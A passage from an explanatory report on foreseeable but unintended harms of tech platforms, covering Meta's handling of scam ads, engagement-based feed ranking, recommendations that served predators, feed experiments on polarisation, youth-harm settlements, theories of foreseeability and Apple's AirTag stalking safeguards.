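Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its disbanding, but had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. He also said that Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese business partners in 18 months. Both statements could be true, but the share halved during the crackdown and climbed most of the way back within months of its end, which suggests that the crackdown had been working. Scammers might still have adapted to the team's methods if it had stayed.

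The agencies' special treatment helps to explain how so many banned ads got through. Meta sells most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies. When its software flags one of their ads, Meta normally leaves the ad running until an employee has checked it. This protects honest advertisers from mistakes, but the check can take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gives scammers enough time to reach huge numbers of people. In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million worth of rule-breaking ads in a month. Over 75% of that spending came from protected accounts. When asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, one employee said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

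Personalised delivery also makes enforcement in a single country less effective. Taiwan and Singapore require platforms to verify advertisers' identities, and Meta found in tests that verification immediately cut scam ads there by up to 29%. But many scammers target several countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the ads more often in the other countries the advertiser had targeted, and staff noted that this moved the harm to those countries.

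Verifying every advertiser worldwide would prevent this. Meta estimated this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, and decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue already came from advertisers it considered verified.

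Outsiders looking for scam ads can search Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on its platforms. In Japan, Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people used to find scams there, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that this was not misleading, since Meta removed the ads from its platforms too. The removals protected people from those ads, but outsiders who find no scams in these searches learn little about the ads that nobody thought to search for.

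### Who sees harmful ads

Ordinary users differ widely in how many of these ads they see. For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues paid American Facebook users to install a browser extension that collected the ads in their feeds for three months. The study ran from November 2021 to September 2022 and analysed 132 people who saw enough ads to analyse. The researchers and two assistants sorted 32,587 ads by hand, checking advertisers' websites and reviews to judge whether an offer was deceptive.

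Fewer than 2% of the ads were deceptive, but just 36 people accounted for 80% of the views of deceptive ads, compared with 60 people for the same share of ordinary ads. A wider group of "problematic" ads made up 12% of the ads that people saw on average, though some people saw them more than three times as often as the typical participant. This group also included clickbait, ads for products that Facebook probably bans, and ads on sensitive subjects such as loans and gambling.

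For participants born before 1980, the share of ads that were problematic was about 5 percentage points higher than for younger participants, and the share that were deceptive was 1.1 points higher. Advertisers were partly responsible, because they included older users in the audiences for deceptive ads and clickbait more often than in those for ordinary ads.

To isolate Facebook's role, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues looked at ads that advertisers had left at the default audience of all 267 million adult users in the United States. Older people still saw more problematic ads, by 7.7 points, and clickbait accounted for more than half of the difference. For deceptive ads alone, the age gap was the same size as before but no longer statistically significant. Hispanic participants saw 2.8 points more deceptive ads than others among these ads, but only 16 participants were Hispanic.

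The study had a small panel, covered only desktop computers, and did not track which ads people clicked on. Its results fit the loop that Meta's documents describe, but they can't show that clicks caused the pattern. The 36 people might have had interests or habits that attracted scam ads from the start.

The researchers recommend that platforms limit how they optimise the delivery of problematic ads, as well as reviewing their content. In the penalty example, Meta could stop using personal predictions for suspected scammers and apply the same 1% action rate to everyone. The scam ad would then score 0.17 for both users and lose both auctions, although the scammer could still raise the bid.

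### Losses and lawsuits

Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, about eight times the 2020 figure, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). Investment scams accounted for $1.1 billion. More than 40% of people who lost money to social media scams said the scam started when they ordered something they saw in an ad. Reported losses were $794 million on Facebook, $425 million on WhatsApp and $234 million on Instagram, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026). Meta owns all three platforms, which together account for about 70% of the total.

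These figures include losses from fake romances and messages from hacked accounts as well as from scam ads. Meta's staff estimated that users faced 22 billion scam attempts a day that did not involve paid ads. On the other hand, most victims never report a loss. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer complaints organisation.

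The losses and the Reuters stories have led to action against Meta in the United States and the EU. In the United States, the Consumer Federation of America sued in April 2026, alleging that Meta had misled users about how safe its platform was. Santa Clara County in California followed in May, and three people who had lost money to crypto scams sued in September. In December, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached EU law (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

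In October Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. The state Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* that Meta knowingly used user data to help advertisers reach the people most likely to respond to scams. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year.

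American courts have so far been reluctant to hold Meta responsible for how it delivers scam ads, because Section 230 gives platforms immunity. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ruled on two cases about ads for fraudulent investments. In one, the plaintiffs argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. The judge held that Section 230 protected Meta, because its tools were "content neutral" and the scammers had chosen to misuse them. In the other, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had helped to create the ads. The judge held that Section 230 did not block that claim, but the plaintiffs still lost, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post by a law professor on Eric Goldman's blog.

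On this reasoning, Meta may be liable if its software writes a scammer's sales pitch, but not if it finds the person most likely to believe the pitch. The newer suits may have a better chance where they rely on Meta's promises to protect its users, because Section 230 covers what other people publish, and Meta made those promises itself.

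## How do recommendation systems cause harm that nobody intended?

The unpaid posts that recommendation systems show can do harm even when everybody involved means well, whereas a scam ad reaches a susceptible person because a fraudster pays for it. These systems rank posts by how each user is likely to respond. Responses are easy to count but only loosely related to what the user wants.

### Why engagement is a poor stand-in for value

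Clicks, comments, shares and watch time are together called engagement. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Ranking this way assumes that people's behaviour reveals their preferences. Often it does, but people also stop to read things that upset them, and argue under posts they would rather not have seen.

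In 2018, Facebook adopted a system for scoring posts that gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a long comment. It multiplied each value by the chance that the user would respond in that way.

| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Long comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photos of her first day home from hospital | 40% | 10% | 3% | 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.80 |
| A stranger's insult about the user's home town | 5% | 20% | 4% | 0.05 + 1.00 + 1.20 = 2.25 |

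A recommendation system that ranks posts by predicted engagement can promote content that users don't want, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose the system counts an angry-face emoji as much as a heart, and a furious comment as much as a kind one. It may then rank an insult above a friend's photos because the insult is likely to draw more reactions and comments in total, even though the user is eight times as likely to "like" the photos and would surely choose them if asked.

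Better predictions would not solve this, because even a perfect forecast of comments would not measure a post's value to the user. Selecting the top posts also makes the problem worse. Engagement reflects that value plus other things, such as outrage or morbid curiosity. Engagement and value may be fairly well correlated across all posts, but a feed first shows the few that score highest out of hundreds, and those are disproportionately posts that scored high because of outrage or curiosity.

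In February 2023, Milli and colleagues measured the gap between what Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users and what those users wanted. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then judged the tweets in random order. The algorithm's choices expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one), and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06, but preferred the chronological ones when the tweets were political, by 0.18, so engagement was a tolerable guide to what they wanted except on politics.

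An obvious remedy is to ask users what they want to see. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets according to each user's answers, which produced a less angry and less partisan selection. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The selection contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with more civil posts might do better.

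### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people. He said that talking to friends was better for users than passively watching videos, and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to The Wall Street Journal showed another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook. A feed full of friends' conversations would have served both motives.

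The Journal's 2021 account of the documents described the points in the example above, along with multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew one another. Facebook also predicted whether people who received a reshared post would respond to it.

Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, abuse and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and concluded that the heavy weight on resharing was amplifying angry voices. In 2019, according to The Washington Post, they confirmed that posts that attracted the angry-face emoji were also disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news.

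In 2020 Facebook stopped using the prediction about further resharing for posts on politics and health. Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further if that meant losing many meaningful interactions, which were by then a target for the company's teams. Facebook also reduced the weight of the angry face in stages, to zero that September. In the example, that change alone would cut the insult's score from 2.25 to 1.25 and put the friend's photos first. Data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. This is good evidence that the weight had caused harm and that Facebook had gained little from it.

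Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades. Both points are fair, but Facebook's data scientists had made a narrower claim, that the change spread worse posts.

### Side effects and gaming

As a side effect, the formula raises the insult in the example even if the person who wrote it never thought about ranking. Some people also game the formula by learning what it rewards and writing to suit it.

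Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the 2018 change to its algorithm had pushed them towards more negative messages. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from about half to 80%. The party broke no rule, and its rivals had the same incentive. Jonah Peretti, the head of the news and entertainment site BuzzFeed, also complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

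Other people used deception to exploit the ranking. In 2021 MIT Technology Review published an internal Facebook report from 2019 on pages that groups in Eastern Europe, many in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran for American audiences. The groups typically copied posts that had already done well elsewhere. Their pages reached 140 million Americans a month. Three-quarters of those people had never followed any of the pages and saw the posts because Facebook's system showed them.

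Removing accounts can stop fake pages, at least until their operators open new ones, but it does nothing about the Polish party or the stranger's insult. Facebook has to change what it rewards to address those. People will also try to exploit any new measure, so somebody has to keep checking which posts it favours.

### Recommendations that served predators

In 2019 Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch, researchers working with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, were studying YouTube in Brazil with software that followed its recommendations thousands of times. When the software started from sexual videos, the recommendations led to videos of younger and younger women, and eventually to home videos of partly clothed children.

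The New York Times reported the findings that June. One of the videos showed a ten-year-old Brazilian girl and her friend playing in a backyard pool. The girls had uploaded it themselves, and it got thousands of views within days and eventually 400,000.

Recommendation software learns that people who watch one video tend to watch another, without needing any information about why. If enough people with a sexual interest in children go from one family's pool video to another's, the system learns to recommend the two together, and then recommends them to more people who behave the same way. A moderator checking each video separately would have found nothing wrong with most of them. The harm came from collecting them for that audience, just as the discrimination in ProPublica's housing ad came from its audience settings.

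In February 2019, YouTube disabled comments on tens of millions of videos of minors after a video blogger drew attention to predatory comments. In June it limited recommendations of videos that it judged to put children at risk. It would not stop recommending videos of children altogether, because recommendations are its biggest source of traffic and creators depend on them. A family that uploads a pool video for its relatives loses nothing if YouTube never recommends it, so ending these recommendations would mainly have hurt people who earn money from videos of children.

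YouTube disputed that its recommendations lead people towards extremes, and the researchers could not see who had watched the videos. Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which people often reached extreme political channels through subscriptions and outside links, which suggests that many were already looking for such material. That objection is weaker for videos of children, because recommendations still help people who are already looking for such videos find them, and each of these viewers leaves the child worse off.

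In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal, working with researchers at Stanford and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reported that Instagram's recommendations helped connect buyers with a network of accounts that advertised child sexual abuse material. After a test account viewed a single account in the network, Instagram began to suggest other apparent sellers and buyers. The sellers misused Instagram deliberately, but the feature that connected them with buyers was the same one that suggests old classmates to users. Meta set up a task force and said that it had taken down 27 such networks in the previous two years.

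That November the Journal described test accounts that followed only young gymnasts, cheerleaders and other child or teenage influencers. Instagram's short-video feed showed them sexualised footage of children and sexual videos of adults, interspersed with ads for well-known brands. Meta called this a manufactured experience that did not represent what billions of people see. It probably was unrepresentative, but testing what Instagram shows predators requires imitating their behaviour.

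### Do feeds change political attitudes?

In 2020 Meta worked with outside academics on experiments during the US presidential election, and the results appeared in 2023. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave a random part of each group a reverse-chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the apps. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both apps. Their political knowledge and attitudes, including how they felt about the other party, did not change significantly.

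Other experiments in the series, each with about 23,000 Facebook users, removed reshared posts or cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. These also left polarisation unchanged.

Two objections limit what we can conclude from these null results. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency changes around the election to reduce misinformation, so the ordinary feed in the comparison probably contained less of it than usual. Milli and colleagues also object that changing individual participants' feeds doesn't change what other people post. A participant with a chronological feed still reads posts that the Polish party, or its American equivalent, wrote for the ranked feed.

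Twitter's ranking algorithm boosted right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). The evidence comes from a trial that the company ran with academics, which put about two million users on a chronological feed for comparison. The trial found no evidence that ranking amplified extreme groups. Germain Gauthier and colleagues later moved X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm on shifted some political opinions to the right, but turning it off did not shift them back, probably because people kept following accounts it had introduced them to. Users' feelings about the other party did not change.

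Newer experiments keep the ranked feed but change how it ranks posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democratic norms. These made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. For a week in the summer of 2024, a browser extension moved such posts down for some people and added more for others.

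The 1,256 people who finished the study rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Time spent on X, likes and reposts did not change significantly. The margin of error on the warmer result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero, although chance would be unlikely to produce almost equal effects in opposite directions.

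In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months that included the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources with varied politics.

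Averaged across the five, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. That gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so this reversed roughly two and a half years of widening. The change for any one person was still tiny, and the researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones, and the effect might be larger if a platform made the change for everybody.

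The effect on business was mixed. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The feed made participants a little less hostile, but they also reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

These results are easier to reconcile if the choice of posts matters more than whether the feed is ranked. A chronological feed shows fewer uncivil posts but more politics and more unreliable sources, and these changes may cancel out. Re-ranking removes the hostile posts directly. Even then the effects on attitudes are small, so it is hard to blame ranking for most of America's polarisation. None of these experiments measured the harm to the children in the YouTube and Instagram cases, which does not depend on anybody's opinions changing.

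### Addictive design in court

American states have argued that the design of Meta's apps harms children, regardless of what the posts contain. New Mexico was the first to take Meta to trial over this. In March 2026 a Santa Fe jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). In August a judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million.

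A larger coalition had sued in 2023, alleging that Meta chose features that drove compulsive use, misled families about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The states said Meta had documented the harm internally and carried on, so they did not accept that it was an innocent side effect. In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the claims before trial, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The trial began in Oakland on 18 August, and the two sides settled eight days later.

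Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion in a settlement covering 47 states, Washington DC and three US territories, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). The total depends on whether companies such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube agree to similar terms in their own settlements. Reported totals of $18 billion include a separate deal in which Meta agreed to pay Texas more than $1 billion. The multistate settlement also ends the states' claims over Cambridge Analytica.

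Meta has ten years to pay. Even the maximum comes to about $1.7 billion a year, or roughly 1% of its 2024 revenue, so the changes to the apps probably matter more than the money. For users under 18, Meta must:

- limit Facebook and Instagram to a combined two hours a day, and block both between midnight and 6am, unless a parent lifts the restriction
- interrupt continuous use after 15 minutes, and again after 60 and 90 minutes
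- stop notifications by default during the school day and from 10pm to 7am
- hide the number of likes, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic procedures
- offer a feed that is not personalised
- respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content

It must also check ages more carefully, and an independent auditor will assess whether the measures work.

Meta admitted no wrongdoing. C.J. Mahoney, its chief legal officer, said he was proud of the company's record on protecting children and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. If Meta's rivals accept similar terms, Meta could have to pay up to $4.9 billion more, and its daily limit for teenagers will fall from two hours to one. Meta may still prefer that, because otherwise teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can switch to TikTok.

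The settlement does much more to limit how long teenagers use the apps than to change what the apps show them. Personalised ranking stays on unless a teenager turns it off. The child advocacy group Fairplay said it was disappointed by this because recommendations can connect children to predators. Most people never change default settings, so most teenagers will probably still see posts chosen by predicted engagement, though for fewer hours a day.

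Gonzalez Rogers signed the judgment on the day of the settlement, and Meta has six months from when it took effect to change its apps, according to PPC Land. That puts the deadline in early 2027. The judgment does not release claims by individuals or school districts, and thousands of their lawsuits continue, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by EPIC, an American privacy group.

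## When is an unintended consequence foreseeable?

People who call a harm "unintended" may mean that nobody wanted it, that nobody predicted it, or that nobody could have predicted it. The states that sued Meta in 2023 said the company had documented the harm to teenagers and carried on. If so, the harm could still be unintended in the first sense, since Meta presumably didn't want teenagers to suffer.

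A company can foresee harm it doesn't intend, as scam ads show. As far as anyone knows, Meta did not want its users to lose their savings. But it had projected that about a tenth of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods, so it can't have been surprised when some users did. American law makes a similar distinction. Someone who knowingly takes an unreasonable risk is reckless, and someone who should have known of the risk is negligent, even if neither wanted the harm.

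Researchers often treat "unintended" as if it meant "unforeseen". *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines unintended consequences as "unforeseen and undesired", and *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines them as "unanticipated, negative outcomes". Both definitions exclude a harm that a firm foresaw, disliked and accepted.

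### Why people fail to anticipate results

The modern discussion goes back to a 1936 article by the American sociologist Robert Merton, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Merton gave five reasons why actions have results that nobody anticipated.

One reason people fail to foresee a consequence is ignorance, including ignorance of things they should have found out. Facebook didn't know that its software had created a "Jew hater" category, apparently because nobody was checking new categories. Another reason is error, such as assuming that a method will keep working in a new situation. Newspapers could catch many discriminatory housing ads by reading them, but that method failed on Facebook.

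Merton called his third reason the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people can want an immediate result so much that they don't consider what follows from it. A team with a target for comments has little reason to ask whether the comments are angry. Basic values can have the same effect, because people who feel bound to act don't weigh the results. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which made believers rich and so undermined the austere life it was meant to support.

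Finally, a public prediction can change what people do. Karl Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer as wealth became concentrated, and Merton argued that this prediction encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process. Similarly, if a firm acts on a warning about its technology and prevents the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm. People mostly remember the warnings that firms ignored, so nobody can easily count how often warnings are right.

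Ignorance is the only one of Merton's reasons that can make a harm unpredictable, and only when the maker had no practical way to learn what it didn't know. When one of the other reasons applies, the maker may have had all the information it needed to predict the harm.

### An excuse, and a reason to be careful with blame

Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, argue that the phrase "unintended consequences" lets people avoid responsibility for risks they knew about. In a composite of several conversations they have had, a man praises a system that clears traffic for ambulances. A colleague points out that it would also allow mass surveillance and give hackers a single target. "Sure," the man replies. "There are always unintended consequences." He concedes that the harms are predictable, but he uses a phrase that suggests they are not and treats the matter as closed.

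Parvin and Pollock also describe an "angel trick", in which people who know about a harm say it falls outside their job. The man in the story says that surveillance is a matter for policymakers and that hospital waiting times fall under another budget. They draw on the policy analyst Frank de Zwart, who argues that policymakers often know their decisions may do harm and go ahead anyway, which makes it useful to ask why they did.

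A composite story can show how the excuse works but not how common it is. Parvin and Pollock accept that outsiders can't know what designers intended, and suggest challenging the claim that nobody could have anticipated the result. Whether someone could have anticipated it is easier to investigate than intent, but people judge this poorly once they know what happened.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a short account of a real event, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account. Others also read a sentence telling them which outcome had occurred, and this sentence was false for three of the four groups that received it.

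Students who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who were told that Britain had won gave it 57%. Over six versions of the experiment, each of the 24 reported outcomes seemed more likely to the students who believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. This about doubled the outcome's perceived odds. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as though they didn't know the result, they still overestimated what they would have known.

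Students' beliefs about who had won also changed which facts seemed important to them. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who thought Britain had won rated this fact's relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. An old email warning about a product can likewise seem more important after a scandal.

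Later attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a success in 2021, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and failures in 2024 and 2025. The evidence still gives good reason to distrust the feeling, years later, that a harm was obvious.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Firms also have a more general defence, which comes from the British scholar David Collingridge. He argued that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012), and that by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* traces the argument to his 1980 book on the social control of technology.

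A technology becomes harder to change partly because people come to depend on it and defend it, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article. Facebook encountered this dependence when it stopped showing the sizes of some customer-list audiences and hundreds of customers asked where the numbers had gone.

Collingridge's best-known answer was to prefer technologies that are easy to correct. He also advised keeping several options open and choosing designs that still perform tolerably when someone makes a mistake. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, de Jong (2025) objects that designers can't make a technology flexible in the right places without some idea of what might go wrong, and that in practice flexibility often amounts to a periodic review.

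Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early and hard to change later, fits a dam or a motorway better than an ad menu. Facebook could remove an option from every advertiser's screen with a software update, so the expense of changing was mostly lost business. The difficulty of predicting effects early is more serious, but Genus and Stirling suggest a partial solution. Knowledge of similar technologies may prevent big mistakes, even when nobody yet knows how the new one will behave.

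### A test based on what people knew at the time

One way to limit hindsight bias is to judge a firm only by facts that were on record before the harm, or before the firm put it right. Three questions bring out most of them:

- Did people already know of this harm from an older medium?
- Had somebody published a warning?
- Was the attack cheap to try?

A warning should count as evidence that a harm was foreseeable only if it names the feature and explains how it could cause that harm. Critics issue vague warnings about almost every new product, and anyone who later picks out the ones that came true makes the same mistake as Fischhoff's students. It also matters how easily the firm could have tried the attack, because a firm that can test it in an afternoon doesn't need to predict the result.

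Discrimination in Facebook housing ads was foreseeable. Newspapers had screened housing ads for discrimination for decades, and ProPublica warned of the problem in October 2016 after buying a Facebook ad that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Any Facebook employee could have run the same test earlier.

The leak of phone numbers through customer lists is harder to judge. In July 2010 Korolova had warned Facebook that its ad statistics could reveal hidden profile information. Facebook introduced customer lists in 2012, and Venkatadri and colleagues later extracted phone numbers from the totals it showed advertisers. Korolova's attack relied on seeing which ad had run, while theirs relied on how Facebook rounded totals and removed duplicates, so her warning would not have led an engineer directly to the flaw. But it did give Facebook a reason to check whether any new figure it showed advertisers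 could reveal something about one person. Statistical agencies had long known that comparing two totals that differ by one person can reveal information about that person. The check would also have been free, because the attack didn't require buying an ad.

The direction of the harm from engagement ranking was predictable, but its size was not. Newspapers and television channels had long found that scandal and crime draw an audience. Facebook adopted its points system in January 2018, and the clearest dated warning came from its data scientists' 2019 findings about posts that drew the angry-face emoji. Facebook, unlike outsiders, could test the formula by giving some users a feed with different weights. Such a test would have shown which existing posts the formula favoured, but not how political parties would change what they wrote.

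| Harm | Older medium | Dated warning | Cheap to try? | Fix | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing ads that exclude people by race | Newspaper ads | October 2016 | Yes, for anybody | March 2019: Facebook agrees to remove the options | 2 years 5 months |
| Phone numbers leaked by list matching | Published statistics | July 2010, about a related leak | Yes, for anybody | March 2018: Facebook withdraws the estimates | 7 years 8 months |
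| Ranking that favours angry posts | Tabloids and television | 2019 at the latest | Only for Facebook | September 2020: the angry face counts for nothing | At least 9 months |

Customer lists didn't exist in 2010, so the delay for phone numbers was shorter than it looks, but the lists were available for more than five years before the fix. None of the fixes was complete; for example, advertisers could still exclude people by proxy after 2019. Once a firm has received a specific warning, though, it can no longer say that it didn't foresee the harm, and "unintended" can only mean that the firm didn't want the harm to happen.

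### What Apple foresaw about stalking

A firm can foresee a kind of misuse but plan for the wrong version of it. In April 2021 Apple launched the AirTag, a $29 coin-sized tracker for keys and bags, according to McNiel's *Apple AirTags*. Any Apple device that picks up the tag's Bluetooth signal sends the tag's location to Apple, which shows it to the owner. With about a billion iPhones in the world, this tracking works very well, including when someone hides a tag in another person's car.

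Apple anticipated that people might use AirTags for stalking. Popular Science's *Apple AirTag has built-in anti-stalking tech* described the safeguards before the product went on sale. An iPhone would alert its user if a stranger's AirTag was travelling with them, and a tag away from its owner for three days would chime. Within days of the announcement, Apple said there was no need to worry about stalking, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple plays down AirTags stalking concerns* (2021).

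These safeguards work best against strangers, but stalkers are very often current or former partners, according to The Verge's *AirTags are dangerous*. The three-day countdown to the tag's chime restarted whenever the tag came back within range of its owner's phone. *Apple AirTags only partly stop stalking* notes that if the stalker lived with the victim, this could happen every night and the tag might never chime. An Apple executive said in the same article that the company chose three days partly to avoid disturbing people who had borrowed a relative's backpack.

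Stalking victims with Android phones got no automatic AirTag alert. The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), an American charity, raised the problem of abusive partners around AirTag's launch, and 9to5Mac's *Apple reveals more about AirTag stalking protections as domestic abuse concerns expressed* highlighted the Android gap.

Apple does poorly on the three questions. Erica Olsen of NNEDV told The Verge that advocates began hearing about small trackers hidden in teddy bears and purse linings five years before the AirTag. The published warnings came at launch, too late to change the original design but early enough for a quick update. Testing the attack required one tag and a willing friend. When a Verge reporter did this in early 2022, the friend heard no chime for 17 hours, and her iPhone didn't alert her until more than 24 hours after they parted. When the reporter's husband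 hid his own tag in her work bag on a Sunday, she got her first alert on Tuesday evening, after a day at the office.

Apple improved AirTag's safeguards in stages. It cut the delay before the chime to between 8 and 24 hours, and in December 2021 it released an Android app that protected only people who knew to install it, according to The Guardian's *‘I didn’t want it anywhere near me’*. In *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (2022), Apple promised earlier alerts and a warning to new owners that tracking people without consent is a crime in many places. In May 2024, three years after AirTag's launch, Apple and Google released a joint system that brought automatic alerts to Android.

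Fortune (2022) called the stalking "entirely predictable". It made that judgment in hindsight, but Olsen's account and the launch-week warnings support it. How much harm AirTags have done is much less clear. Apple said that misuse was rare. Fortune, discussing police records from eight departments, noted that even the country's eight largest local forces serve only 7% of the population and that some victims never go to the police. Most of the six advocates The Verge interviewed had not met a case involving an AirTag. Many of those it spoke to thought the product did more good than harm, because it is so good at finding lost things and because Apple faces much more scrutiny than the many other companies that sell trackers.

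Faster alerts also have a drawback, because people who get many false alarms may ignore a real one. That risk might justify a delay of some hours, but it doesn't explain why Android users had to wait three years.

### "We can't anticipate everything"

Firms often answer criticism by saying that they can't anticipate everything. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues in CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm* that they use this as a reason not to look at all. He suggests starting with past failures, which public databases of AI incidents now record. A firm can also imagine its product under a different business model. Imagining Facebook as a subscription service, with no reason to keep people on the site for as long as possible, makes the risk of compulsive use easier to see. Hammond also suggests asking the people who will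 use a product to describe how it might go wrong.

Outsiders can foresee harms long before a product is common. Wu and colleagues held three workshops on devices that transmit touch over a distance, for example to let someone feel a hug from a partner abroad. The 24 participants, who included potential users, lawyers, psychologists and engineers, foresaw that the devices could expose people to physical harassment and make consent harder to establish. Nobody can yet tell whether they judged the seriousness of these problems correctly, but a maker who sells such a device without a way to refuse a touch will not be able to claim that the problems were unforeseeable.

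De Jong describes a long-running worry among philosophers of technology that speculation about unlikely futures takes attention away from present problems. A firm with limited time should therefore start with harms that have a precedent, that someone has specifically warned about, or that are easy to test for.

The defence does hold for details. Nobody could have expected Facebook to predict that an interest in "The Breakfast Club (movie)" would become a proxy for race. But four years before Facebook removed its sensitive targeting options in 2022, Speicher and colleagues had explained how an advertiser could replace a deleted category with an ordinary interest. Facebook therefore had good reason to expect that some interest would work as a substitute.

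## Why do firms fail to foresee misuse or to act on warnings?

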